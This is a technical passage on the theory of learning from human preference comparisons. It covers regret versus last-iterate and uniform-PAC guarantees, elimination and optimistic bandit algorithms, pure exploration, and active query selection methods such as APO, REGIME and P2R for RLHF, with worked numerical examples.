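A learner that can choose its prompts can solve the hard case easily. Suppose it always picks the prompt with the largest uncertainty w_t, with λ = 1. Both kinds of prompt start with an uncertainty of 1. After one comparison on a good prompt, the uncertainty falls to 0.71 for good prompts but only to 0.94 for the bad one, so the learner picks the bad prompt in the second round. If a wins both comparisons, as it almost always does, the maximum-likelihood estimate is exactly θ*. Das and colleagues' active algorithm chooses prompts by a similar measure,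 but their general upper bound is too loose to show that it succeeds here. The bound grows with √κ, which is about 10,000 in this example. At T = 500, the factor √(κd/T) alone is about 630, although no policy can have a gap above 9.2.

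## What a regret bound proves about the final policy

Suppose a learner uses an optimal policy in every round except rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when its policy has a gap of 1. On the A, B, C prompt, it would always answer C in those rounds and A in the others. For simplicity, it uses the same policy for both responses. By round T = 1,024 it has used the worse policy 11 times, so its cumulative regret is 11 and its average gap is about 0.011. Its regret grows only like log T, and a typical bound of order √T would allow about 32. But 1,024 is a power of two, so the last iterate always answers C and has a gap of 1.

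The last gap equals R(T) − R(T − 1), so calculating it requires the exact value of both regrets. A regret bound gives only an upper limit on each, which doesn't limit their difference. A longer run doesn't help either, because the learner makes the same mistake again in round 2,048.

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill show in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that for any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, a learner can stay within the bound and still make mistakes forever. They take a function L(t) that also grows without limit but stays below the bound, and construct a learner whose policy has a gap of ε each time L(t)/ε passes a whole number. With ε = 1 and L(t) = log₂ t, these gaps occur in rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on. If total regret instead stays below a fixed constant forever, the gaps must tend to zero, although the constant alone doesn't determine how soon.

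### From an average to one policy

A regret bound does limit the average gap. If the learner picks one of its T rounds uniformly at random and hands over the policy from that round, the expected gap is

(1/T) Σ gap(π_t) = R(T)/T.

A bound of order √T on regret therefore gives a bound of order 1/√T on the expected gap of a random iterate.

At least one iterate has a gap of R(T)/T or less, since the smallest of a set of numbers can't exceed their average. The regret bound doesn't identify that iterate. Ju and Lan (2025) observe in *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* that much of reinforcement learning theory covers only the average or the best iterate, and that the best one is not easy to find from data.

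If the gaps never increase, the last iterate is at least as good as the average. Every earlier gap is then at least as large as the last, so the last gap is at most R(T)/T. This condition usually can't be guaranteed when the learner explores, because exploring sometimes means using a worse policy to gain information.

A weaker condition is that the gap never rises by more than a small amount s from one round to the next. If the last gap is g, the gap was at least g − s one round earlier, at least g − 2s two rounds earlier, and so on. In a long enough run, those rounds alone add at least g²/(2s) to the regret, so g is at most √(2s·R(T)). With a regret of 11 and s = 0.001, the last gap is at most about 0.15. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a learner can meet this condition by moving at most s of its probability between responses in each round. The learner in the counterexample instead jumps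 from A to C in one round.

These calculations count one policy per round. Under two-policy regret, the main policies' gaps can total up to 2R(T), so a random main iterate has an expected gap of at most 2R(T)/T. The factor of two is necessary if the second policy is always optimal. The factor almost disappears for Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, whose second policy is the previous round's main policy. Every policy except the first and last then counts twice at half weight, so the main policies' total gap exceeds R(T) by at most half of the last gap.

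A bound on weak regret, one of the two standard measures in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026), doesn't convert in this way into a bound on the final policy's gap. If a learner compares A with C in every round, its weak regret is zero, but a policy picked at random from those it used has an expected gap of 0.5.

A small average gap doesn't guarantee that a randomly drawn iterate has a small gap. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches k times its mean is at most 1/k. If the average gap is 0.1, a random iterate's gap is therefore at most 1.0 with 90% confidence, which is already true of every policy on the A, B, C prompt. The average alone can't give a stronger guarantee, since 900 iterates that always answer A and 100 that always answer C also have an average gap of 0.1. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence would require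 an average of 0.01, which takes 100 times as many rounds when the average shrinks like 1/√T.

Drawing several iterates is much more efficient. Each has a gap below twice the average with probability at least one half, so the chance that none of five independent draws does is at most 1 in 32. The learner still has to identify one that does.

### Mixtures

Returning a uniform mixture of all the iterates avoids having to choose one, and the mixture's suboptimality is exactly R(T)/T when regret counts one policy per round. If the regret bound holds with 95% probability, the bound on the mixture does too, without Markov's inequality. For the low-regret version of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' algorithm, this gives a suboptimality bound of the same order as the one they prove for the pure-exploration version.

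Under the KL-regularised objective, a mixture can do better than the average of its iterates. For a single-turn task, it gives response a the probability

π̄(a|x) = (1/T) Σ π_t(a|x).

Expected reward is linear in these probabilities and the KL divergence is convex, so the objective J_η is concave. The value of the mixture is therefore at least the average of the iterates' values. The exact difference is

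J_η(π̄) − (1/T) Σ J_η(π_t) = (1/η) · (1/T) Σ KL(π_t ‖ π̄).

The improvement is largest when the iterates disagree and regularisation is strong. The table shows the running example with η = 1, a uniform reference policy and two iterates, one that always answers A and one that always answers B.

| Policy | Average reward | KL divergence from reference | Regularised value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
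| Always A | 1.000 | 1.099 | −0.099 | 0.821 |
| Always B | 0.900 | 1.099 | −0.199 | 0.921 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.950 | 0.405 | 0.545 | 0.178 |
| Optimal policy | 0.798 | 0.076 | 0.722 | 0 |

The two iterates have an average gap of 0.871, and mixing them removes log 2, about 0.693, of it.

The inequality applies to the probabilities of whole responses. Averaging the iterates' next-token probabilities or network weights produces a different policy, which may be worse than every iterate. The same problem arises in tasks with several steps. If one iterate steers a robot to the left of an obstacle and another steers it to the right, drawing one iterate per attempt gives a safe route, but drawing a new one at every step could send the robot into the obstacle.

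### The price of choosing a checkpoint

Most developers want to hand over one policy, so they save checkpoints during training and test them. Suppose they compare each checkpoint with the same fixed opponent, such as the reference policy, using prompts and labels kept out of training. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of a win rate measured from n independent comparisons:

P(|measured − true| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

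With 20 checkpoints, the probability that at least one measurement is off by ε or more is at most 20 times the bound for a single checkpoint. For ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence in all 20 measurements, Hoeffding's inequality gives n ≥ log(800)/0.005, or about 1,340 comparisons per checkpoint and 27,000 in total. This bound is conservative, and the usual normal approximation gives about 910 per checkpoint.

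The checkpoint with the highest measured win rate may be up to 0.1 worse than the best of the 20, because its measurement may be 0.05 too high and the best one's 0.05 too low. For two closely matched responses, 0.1 in win rate corresponds to about 0.4 units of reward. If the opponent always answers B, such a test reliably rejects a checkpoint that always answers C, which wins 29% of the time. It can't reliably separate a checkpoint that always answers A, which wins 52.5%, from one that always answers B. Separating those two would take about 21,400 comparisons per checkpoint. Testing also selects for win rate, and when outcomes are random, the policy with the highest win rate can differ from the one with the highest average reward.

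The 27,000 comparisons are a modest number for a large project, about 2% of the 1.4 million that the LLaMA 2 team collected online, but they are 26 times the number of training labels in a run of 1,024 rounds. Adding checkpoints barely changes the number of comparisons each one needs, so the total grows almost in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Testing 1,000 checkpoints takes about 2,120 comparisons each, or 2.1 million in total.

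The developers' choice of checkpoints also matters. If they save the policies from 20 rounds drawn at random, each policy has a probability of at most 0.8 of having a gap at least 1.25 times the average. The probability that all 20 have gaps that large is at most about 1%, so the set almost certainly contains a policy nearly as good as the average. Saving checkpoints at regular intervals doesn't guarantee this. In the counterexample, saving every 64th policy produces 16 checkpoints, and five of them always answer C, although only about 1% of all policies do.

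### Limiting the number of bad rounds

Some learners come with a stronger guarantee than a regret bound. Let N_ε be the number of rounds, in a run that never ends, in which the policy's gap is larger than ε. An ordinary PAC guarantee limits N_ε for one value of ε chosen in advance. Dann and colleagues define uniform-PAC, under which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

N_ε ≤ F(δ, ε) for all ε > 0 at once,

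where F is a polynomial in 1/ε and log(1/δ). The learner in the counterexample isn't uniform-PAC, because its gap exceeds 0.5 infinitely often. A learner that settles on B isn't either, since its gap exceeds 0.05 in every round.

A uniform-PAC guarantee with F = C/ε² implies a regret bound of order √T. If the n-th largest gap is g, at least n rounds have gaps above any ε smaller than g, so n can't exceed C/g². The n-th largest gap is therefore at most √(C/n), and the T largest add up to at most 2√(CT). Dann and colleagues prove this with logarithmic factors included, and also show that the gaps tend to zero with probability at least 1 − δ.

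A PAC guarantee for one value of ε gives a weaker regret bound than the √T rate. The learner may have C/ε² very bad rounds and a gap of ε in all the others, so its regret can be of order C/ε² + εT. For a known T, the best ε is of order T^(−1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 at the √T rate. If ε stays fixed while the run continues, regret can grow in proportion to T.

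Dann and colleagues also prove that a PAC guarantee for small enough ε rules out sublinear expected regret over an unlimited run. To make only finitely many mistakes, a learner has to stop trying the response that looks worse, and in some problems it has a positive probability of dropping the better one. If a learner settles on B instead of A with probability 0.05, its expected regret is at least 0.005T in the long run, even though its regret is low in the other 95% of runs. When T is known in advance, the learner can set δ to 1/T, which keeps this contribution to expected regret constant.

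The UBEV algorithm was the first with a uniform-PAC guarantee for reinforcement learning with a finite set of states, and *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) extends the criterion to more general models of the environment. But uniform-PAC still doesn't guarantee that the last iterate at a given T is good. A learner can meet the criterion with one bad round in an otherwise perfect run. If that is round 1,000,000 and training stops there, the developer gets a policy with a gap of 1.

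### A limit in every round

The uniform last-iterate guarantee rules out this possibility because, with probability at least 1 − δ, it keeps the gap of π_t below a bound F(δ, t) in every round. Liu, Wang and colleagues take F to be a power of 1/t times logarithmic factors, and call an algorithm near-optimal if F is of order 1/√t up to logarithmic factors.

If the gap in round t is at most t^(−p), it can exceed ε only while t is below ε^(−1/p), so at most ε^(−1/p) rounds have gaps above ε. The guarantee therefore implies uniform-PAC, with the 1/ε² rate at p = ½. The table compares the criteria, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

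| Guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ | Implied limit on R(T) | Do the gaps tend to zero? | Useful limit on the gap of π_T? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret of order √T | √T | Not necessarily | No |
| PAC for one fixed ε | Can grow like εT | Not necessarily | No |
| Uniform-PAC at rate 1/ε² | √T | Yes | No |
| Uniform last-iterate at rate 1/√t | √T | Yes | 1/√T |

If the smallest positive gap is Δ, the last guarantee also keeps total regret below a limit that doesn't depend on T, because once F falls below Δ, only optimal policies meet the guarantee. This doesn't contradict the log T lower bound for strong regret in dueling bandits, which applies to expected regret, whereas this limit may fail with probability δ.

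Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that 1/√t is the fastest possible rate by adding up the policy's suboptimality over all rounds. If it shrank like t^(−1/2−α) for some positive α below ½, regret would grow only like T^(1/2−α), which contradicts known results in bandit theory. A more direct argument is that a learner needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell apart two actions whose rewards differ by Δ. So for any round t, there is a problem where the rewards differ by about 1/√t and the learner is still likely to choose the wrong action. Chen and colleagues prove a round-by-round result of this kind for a family of bandits that each have a different best arm. They show that the probability of choosing an inferior arm stays above a positive constant up to a round that depends on the number of arms and the difficulty of the problem.

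### Why elimination works

It is hard to keep exploring while holding the policy's suboptimality to about 1/√t in every round t. An obvious method is to explore all responses uniformly with a small probability p_t and otherwise use the response that looks best. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* notes that this can't achieve the 1/√t rate. If p_t is t^(−1/3), the learner has made about t^(2/3) exploratory observations by round t, so its estimation error is about t^(−1/3), and exploration adds a gap of the same order. Lowering p_t increases the estimation error, and raising it increases the gap from exploration.

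The remedy is to explore uniformly only among responses that could still be nearly the best. In successive elimination, one of the algorithms that Liu, Wang and colleagues analyse, the learner tries all remaining arms in turn. After s observations of an arm, it takes the arm's true reward to lie within

√(log(4Ks²/δ)/(2s))

of the observed average, where K is the number of arms. This width comes from Hoeffding's inequality, with the failure probabilities added up over all arms and all s. The learner drops an arm for good when the top of its interval lies below the bottom of another arm's interval.

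With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true reward, so the learner never drops the best arm. A bad arm can remain in use only while the intervals are wide compared with its gap. The proof shows that any arm still in use in round t has a gap of at most √(14K log(4Kt²/δ)/t). The guarantee therefore holds whichever remaining arm the learner explores. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound ensures that the learner has dropped the worse arm by about round 77,000.

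Liu, Wang and colleagues also turn suitable low-regret algorithms into ones with this guarantee by running them in phases of increasing length and dropping bad arms after each phase. A regret bound alone isn't enough, because the algorithm also has to produce accurate estimates for every remaining arm. Exp3.P, one of the algorithms they use, does this by always giving each remaining arm at least a small probability of being chosen.

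Elimination becomes hard when there are many policies. For reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and H steps, the elimination algorithm has a 1/√t guarantee but considers all A^(SH) deterministic policies. With 10 states, two actions and 10 steps, there are about 10³⁰ of them.

### Why optimistic algorithms return to bad arms

An optimistic algorithm chooses the arm that would be best if every uncertain reward were as high as the data plausibly allow. The standard version, UCB, adds a bonus of √(log(2t²/δ)/N) to an arm's estimated reward, where t is the current round and N is the number of times it has tried the arm. The bonus of an untried arm grows with log t until UCB tries that arm again. UCB therefore returns to every bad arm infinitely often and loses the same expected reward each time, so no bound on per-round suboptimality that shrinks to zero can hold in every round.

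In the long run, UCB behaves much like the learner in the counterexample. It tries a bad arm about log(2t²/δ)/Δ² times by round t. With a gap of Δ = 1, each new mistake eventually comes at a round number about 1.65 times that of the previous one.

The algorithm lil'UCB gives each arm a bonus that depends only on N, the number of times that arm has been pulled, and is roughly √((log log N + log(6/δ))/N). An arm's bonus stays constant while the arm isn't pulled, so the algorithm tries each bad arm only finitely many times. It is near-optimal by the uniform-PAC criterion, but Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that it can't have a near-optimal uniform last-iterate guarantee, because its last mistake can come too late.

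The proof uses two arms with fixed, noiseless rewards that differ by Δ. The algorithm tries the worse arm only if that arm's bonus exceeds the better arm's bonus by at least Δ. Each try slightly reduces the worse arm's bonus. Just before the last try, this bonus exceeds Δ by an amount of order Δ² or less, so the better arm's bonus can be no larger than that amount. Since an arm's bonus shrinks roughly like 1/√N after N uses, the algorithm must have used the better arm at least about 1/Δ⁴ times. The last try of the worse arm therefore happens in a round t of order 1/Δ⁴ or later, which means the gap Δ is at least of order t^(−1/4). A near-optimal guarantee would require a gap of about t^(−1/2).

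When Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the last mistake comes after round 145,000, according to the explicit formula in the proof. If its confidence intervals hold, successive elimination is certain to have dropped the worse arm within about half that many rounds. The algorithm's total regret is still low because it uses the worse arm at most about 1,400 times.

The result applies to bonuses of this general form, so it doesn't rule out every optimistic algorithm. It also leaves open whether lil'UCB has a uniform last-iterate guarantee at some slower rate. Optimism may still be better for short runs, since Liu, Wang and colleagues say that optimistic algorithms typically have lower regret at first and fall behind only after elimination has removed all the inferior arms.

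### Comparisons instead of rewards

These theorems assume that the learner observes a noisy reward for every action it takes. Ju and Lan also prove a high-probability bound for the last iterate, but their learner observes costs rather than preferences. *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) continues the research on last iterates in bandits. The established criteria for learning from comparisons are older. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) covers cumulative regret, sample complexity and PAC learning. Neither uniform-PAC nor the uniform last-iterate guarantee seems to have an established version for preference feedback.

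The elimination argument carries over to a small, fixed set of responses under the Bradley–Terry model. The learner compares all remaining pairs equally often and drops a response when its win rate against another is below one half by more than the Hoeffding width. The best response wins at least half of its comparisons with any other in expectation, so with high probability the learner never drops it. A response with a gap Δ of up to 1 loses to the best one with probability at least ½ + 0.23Δ, which limits how long it can remain in use. With K responses, those still in use in round t have gaps of order at most K√(log(Kt/δ)/t), and this bound applies to both responses in every comparison.

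On the A, B, C prompt with δ = 0.05, such a learner would typically drop C after about 145 comparisons of each pair, and B after about 20,000 comparisons with A. A language model has far too many possible responses to compare every pair, so the learner would have to eliminate responses using a reward estimate shared across prompts. Liu, Wang and colleagues do this for linear rewards that the learner observes directly, with a bound of order √(d³ log(dt/δ)/t) when the set of actions is infinite. An extension to comparisons would also have to handle the flat parts of the logistic function.

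## Exploring only for the final policy

A developer who cares only about the output policy can let the learner try any response during training, even bad ones. Bandit theorists call this pure exploration, in which the learner chooses each trial for the information it provides and ignores the reward it loses. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, give the example of a company that tests several formulas for a cosmetic cream and cares mainly about the one it later sells. They first became interested in the problem through programs that play Go, where simulating a bad move takes as much computing time as simulating a good one.

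### How low regret slows the search

In this model, the learner pulls one of K arms per round, observes a random reward between 0 and 1, and recommends an arm after n rounds. Bubeck and colleagues prove that keeping cumulative regret low limits how good the recommendation can be. Suppose the arms pay either 0 or 1, and on every such problem the learner's expected regret is at most C·f(n), where the constant C can depend on the problem. Then for any three or more arms with different average rewards, all below 1, there is an ordering of the arms for which

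expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) e^(−D·f(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the best two arms and D doesn't depend on n.

Good low-regret algorithms such as UCB have regret of order log n on a fixed problem, which is the best possible rate. With f(n) = log n, the bound becomes (Δ/2) n^(−D), so simple regret can fall only polynomially. A learner that pulls all arms equally often and recommends the one with the highest average does much better in the long run. Its expected simple regret is at most

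Σ Δ_i e^(−Δ_i²⌊n/K⌋), summed over the inferior arms,

which shrinks exponentially, although its cumulative regret grows in proportion to n. No learner can beat an exponential rate on every problem, because regret never exceeds n and the theorem therefore always applies with f(n) = n.

The proof considers a run of bad luck in which every pull of the best arm pays 0. A low-regret learner must soon stop pulling such an arm, because if it really did always pay 0, each pull would add μ₂, the average reward of the second-best arm, to the regret. The learner can therefore pull it only about C·f(n)/μ₂ times. The probability that all these pulls pay 0 is at least (1 − μ₁)^(C·f(n)/μ₂), where μ₁ is the best arm's true average. This probability is exponentially small in the regret, but not in n. By the same reasoning, the worst arm also pays only zeros with a probability of this kind. When both happen,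 the learner has identical data on the two arms and can't tell them apart. It would make the same recommendation if they swapped places, so in at least one of the two orderings it misses the best arm with probability at least one half.

The theorem excludes arms that always give a reward of 1, because the argument relies on a run of zeros, which such an arm can never produce. The theorem also has to allow for reordering the arms, because a learner that always recommends the first arm has zero simple regret whenever the best arm comes first.

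A similar argument works for comparisons on the A, B, C prompt. Suppose the learner knows that C has reward 0 and that one of A and B has reward 1.0 and the other 0.9, but not which is which. A single label changes the relative likelihood of the two cases by a factor of at most e^0.1. Every comparison of two different responses adds at least 0.05 to averaged regret, so a learner whose expected regret is at most R in both cases makes at most 20R informative comparisons on average. In at least one case, it fails to choose the best response with probability at least ½e^(−4R). If R grows like log T, this probability can fall no faster than polynomially in T.

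### When low-regret learners still do better

The theorem describes long-run behavior, which can take many rounds to appear. For example, suppose three arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a learner has C = 10 and f(n) = log n. The lower bound on its simple regret is about 0.05·n^(−20.8). The upper bound for uniform exploration drops below this only after about 70,000 rounds, when both are near 10^(−102). Bubeck and colleagues likewise note that, in their simulations, simple regret is often too small for a computer to represent by the time uniform exploration should do better.

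They find that UCB often gives a better recommendation than equal exploration at moderate sample sizes, especially when there are many arms. With 20 arms, equal exploration gives each arm only 5% of the pulls, while UCB soon concentrates on the arms that still look good, which are the ones the learner has to tell apart. In simulations with 20 arms, averaged over 10,000 repetitions, the results were mixed at small sample sizes and favored UCB at moderate ones. Raising the parameter α, which scales UCB's bonus for rarely tried arms, makes UCB explore more. A larger α raises the bound on cumulative regret and lowers the bound on simple regret.

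The conflict between the two criteria disappears in worst-case theory. The table compares how simple regret shrinks on one fixed problem with how it shrinks on the hardest problem for each n, ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Fixed problem | Hardest problem for each n |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pulls, then the highest average | e^(−cn) | √(K log K / n) |
| UCB, then the most-pulled arm | n^(−2(α−1)) | √(αK log n / n) |
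| Lower bound for any method | e^(−c′n) | √(K/n) |

The hardest problem changes with n, and its gap Δ is about √(K/n). Substituting this into e^(−Δ²n/K) gives e^(−1) for every n, so the exponential decay has barely begun. In this regime, one algorithm can achieve both √T regret and 1/√T suboptimality, up to logarithmic factors. On a fixed problem, the same algorithm may have regret of order log T, in which case its suboptimality can shrink only polynomially. Language models have many responses of nearly equal quality, so the worst-case rates are likely to be more relevant at realistic labelling budgets.

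A pure-exploration learner can also be turned into a low-regret one. Bubeck and colleagues alternate single exploratory rounds with increasingly long stretches of following the current recommendation. After n rounds, the learner has explored only about √(2n) times. If simple regret falls like 1/√s after s exploratory rounds, cumulative regret is of order n^(3/4), which is sublinear but worse than √n.

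### The cost of telling A from B

The hardest part of the running example is telling A from B. The earlier figure of about 1,100 direct comparisons for 95% confidence comes from this calculation:

1.645² × 0.249 / 0.025² ≈ 1,080

Here 1.645 is the number of standard errors for 95% one-sided confidence, 0.249 is the variance of one label, and 0.025 is how far A's win rate exceeds one half. Each of these comparisons adds 0.05 to averaged regret, for a total of about 54.

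A learner that picked A or B at random and used it for both responses would also lose 0.05 per round on average. The two criteria start to favour different behaviour once the learner has good evidence. After 1,080 comparisons, the learner's expected loss is 0.005 per round if it uses the winner for both responses, compared with 0.05 if it keeps testing.

Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes about 2,740 more comparisons. These comparisons lower cumulative regret only if at least about 25,000 rounds follow. A fixed-budget learner judged on its output policy should make them anyway, because they reduce its expected suboptimality from 0.005 to 0.0001.

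Pure exploration doesn't require bad responses. Here, comparing A and B directly is the quickest way to find the best response and also adds the least regret. The learner could instead compare each with C and subtract one estimate from the other, but reaching 95% confidence this way takes about 5,400 comparisons and adds about 2,800 to regret.

### Asking about the most uncertain pair

Das and colleagues designed Active Preference Optimization (APO) for choosing comparisons across many prompts. In each round, the learner does the following:

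1. It estimates the reward weights θ̂_t by maximum likelihood from all earlier labels.
2. For every prompt, it finds the pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain.
3. It picks the prompt whose pair has the largest uncertainty and asks an annotator to compare the two responses.

After T rounds, the learner averages all its estimates and answers each prompt with the response that has the highest reward under the average.

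APO measures uncertainty by √(zᵀH_t⁻¹z), where

H_t = λI + Σ σ′(θ̂_tᵀz_s) z_s z_sᵀ, summed over s < t.

This is the design matrix with each past comparison weighted by how informative its label is expected to be. A comparison between two equally good responses has weight 0.25, while one with an estimated difference of 5 has weight 0.0066. Because the weights depend on θ̂_t, earlier labels influence which pair APO chooses next.

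Das and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap on the worst prompt is at most of order

S^(3/2) · √(κd/T) · √(d log(ST/d) + log(T/δ)) · √log(1 + T/(λκd)),

where S bounds the length of the weight vector. Apart from S and the logarithms, this is d√(κ/T). The bound covers every prompt because, in each round, no pair on any prompt is more uncertain than the pair that APO chooses. The uncertainty of the chosen pairs therefore also limits the error in comparing the best response with the output policy's response. A standard result, the elliptic potential lemma, shows that the squared uncertainties of the chosen pairs, measured with the unweighted design matrix, add up to at most order d log T. Their average therefore shrinks like 1/T. Converting from the weighted matrix to the unweighted one introduces the factor √κ.

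An earlier method by Mehta and colleagues (2023) chooses the second response at random, and its bound grows with κ instead of √κ. At a reward range of 10, κ is about 22,000, and this difference multiplies the required number of labels by the same factor. Das and colleagues also object that a random second response usually loses, so the label provides little information. They believe that √κ is unavoidable when suboptimality is measured in reward, because even a large difference in reward may barely change the win probability. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) aims to avoid the same exponential factor in online RLHF, also under the Bradley–Terry model.

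APO selects responses without checking whether they could still be the best. On the A, B, C prompt with one feature per response, it keeps selecting C because it gives uncertainty about C the same weight as uncertainty about A and B. It needs about 2,500 comparisons before its latest estimate ranks A above B with 95% confidence, and adds about 980 to averaged regret. Comparing A and B directly takes fewer than half as many and adds 54, but a learner that starts without information has to rule out C first.

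A more general version of APO does drop responses. It works with a class of win-probability functions instead of rewards, and assumes that each prompt has a response that wins at least half its comparisons with every other response. The learner discards responses that the data show to be clearly worse, compares the most uncertain remaining pair, and drops a prompt once it has only one response left. Its bound is also of order 1/√T. For the Bradley–Terry model, however, the bound grows with κ because the proof doesn't use the special properties of the logistic function.

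### What the APO experiments measured

Das and colleagues tested a simplified version that picks pairs in batches from a fixed pool. It uses the unweighted design matrix, which takes less computation to update. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then trains the language model on the final reward estimate with a KL penalty. The theorem doesn't cover this step, because it applies to a policy that always gives the response with the highest estimated reward.

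In the first experiment, GPT-2 had to complete film reviews from the IMDb dataset in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the preferences instead of human annotators. The reward model trained on APO's choice of 5% of the 5,000 pairs was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. Das and colleagues then trained one policy with APO's reward model from 10% of the pairs, and another with the best random-selection reward model, which used 40%. The APO policy won 60% of comparisons between the two. It also did better against the original fine-tuned model than a policy trained with Mehta and colleagues' method did.

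The second experiment used gemma-2b and single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. A Mistral-7B reward model served as the true reward. With 2,000 training pairs for each method, the APO policy again won 60% of comparisons on 2,000 test prompts. The standard error from the choice of prompts is about one percentage point, but this doesn't account for differences between training runs.

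The researchers deliberately made the second dataset difficult. Of its 8,000 training pairs, 4,500 (56%) had reward differences between −1 and 1, compared with about 43% of pairs in the source data. They expected random selection to do badly on this mix, so APO's advantage could be smaller on ordinary data. Both experiments support using active selection to save labels, but neither tests how well it works when people disagree.

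### Choosing every comparison before the first label

APO normally has to wait for labels before it can choose the next comparison. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) introduces REGIME, which removes this delay for tasks with several steps by choosing all its trajectories before anyone labels them.

The learner first explores the environment without rewards to build a model of how actions change the state. It uses the model to predict the average features φ̂(π) of each policy, then repeatedly chooses the two policies that maximise

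√[(φ̂(π) − φ̂(π′))ᵀ Σ_n⁻¹ (φ̂(π) − φ̂(π′))],

where Σ_n records the feature differences between the pairs already chosen. This formula doesn't depend on any label. The learner runs all the chosen pairs, sends the resulting trajectories to annotators together, fits the reward by maximum likelihood, and computes the best policy under that estimate. Annotators can work in parallel, and the same trajectories can serve for learning several different rewards, provided that all are linear in the same features.

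Zhan and colleagues prove that the output policy is within ε of optimal with high probability after a number of labels of order κ²d²/ε², leaving out logarithms, the horizon and the bounds on features and weights. They compare this with an earlier online algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues for problems with finite numbers of states and actions, S and A:

| Method | Trajectory pairs | Human labels |
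|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² |
| REGIME | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | κ²d²/ε² |

REGIME saves labels because people don't need to judge the trajectories it uses only to learn about the environment. The saving depends strongly on κ. With 100 states, 10 actions and d = 10, the environment term S²Ad is one million. If κ is about 5.1, REGIME needs about 2,600/ε² labels, compared with one million/ε² for the earlier algorithm. If trajectory rewards can differ by 5, κ is about 150 and REGIME needs about 2.3 million/ε² labels, only 30% fewer than the earlier algorithm.

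The table counts trajectories as well as labels because trajectories may be hard to collect in a real environment. When transitions are also linear in known features, the number of trajectories that a variant of REGIME needs does not depend on the number of states. The variant still explores without regard to reward, so neither version limits cumulative regret. For example, a robot running REGIME could repeatedly try a harmful policy just because the policy's features are unusual.

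Zhan and colleagues also reduce the dependence on κ by asking annotators to compare single actions instead of whole trajectories. An annotator sees a state and two actions, and judges which would lead to more reward if the best policy were followed afterwards. The relevant κ then depends on how much one action can affect the reward. If a trajectory's reward can vary by 10 but the effect of one action by only 1, κ falls from about 22,000 to 5.1. But the annotator's task is harder, because it requires predicting the long-term results of an action under a policy that is not yet known.

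### Asking only when the reward is unclear

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows how to turn an existing reinforcement learning algorithm into one that learns from comparisons. Its preference-to-reward interface (P2R) gives the algorithm estimated rewards and queries people only when it can't estimate a reward accurately enough.

P2R first runs a random policy once and keeps its trajectory, τ₀, as a fixed reference. It also maintains a set of reward functions that fit the labels so far. When the reinforcement learning algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, P2R checks whether all functions in the set roughly agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀). If they do, it returns this difference without asking people. Otherwise, it has people compare τ with τ₀ m times, estimates the reward difference from the observed win rate, and removes reward functions that fit the new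 estimate badly. On the A, B, C prompt with C as the reference, a win rate of 0.731 for A would give A an estimated reward of 1.0 relative to C.

Suppose the original algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy from N samples even if every reward is off by up to g. Wang and colleagues prove that, with P2R, it still needs only N samples, plus a number of labels of order

d_R²κ²/g²,

where d_R measures the complexity of the class of reward functions and is roughly d for linear rewards. The number of labels doesn't depend directly on N. For a problem with S states, A actions and H steps, in which people compare single state–action pairs, one choice of algorithm needs about H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²κ²/ε² labels. With SA = 1,000 and H = 10, that is a million episodes and 100 million × κ² labels, both divided by ε². The result therefore shows that preferences are enough to learn a good policy, but doesn't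 promise that the labels will be cheap.

The fixed reference is part of the reason. A random trajectory is usually poor, so a good one beats it almost every time, and large reward differences take more comparisons to measure. Measuring a difference of 1 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 2,000 comparisons, while measuring a difference of 5 equally precisely takes about 60,000. The m answers must also be independent, but a person who judges the same pair repeatedly will probably give the same answer. Wang and colleagues raise this problem for an extension in which people rank several trajectories at once, but it applies to repeated pairwise comparisons too. Since τ₀ is in every comparison, averaged regret rises by at least half of τ₀'s gap each time P2R consults an annotator.

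The method needs some randomness in the answers. Wang and colleagues prove that if people always choose the trajectory with the higher reward, comparisons may not determine the best policy. Such answers reveal only the order of the trajectories, but to choose between a safe policy and one that sometimes does very well and sometimes badly, a learner also needs to know how much the rewards differ. The same problem arises if the learner doesn't know how reward differences translate into win probabilities.

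### Optimal design for preference queries

Statisticians have long studied how to choose measurements in advance to make an estimate as accurate as possible, a field called optimal experimental design. A D-optimal design consists of the comparisons that maximise the determinant of the design matrix, which minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid. Adding a comparison z multiplies the determinant by 1 + w_t(z)², so whenever the practical version of APO selects a single pair, it chooses the one that increases the determinant most.

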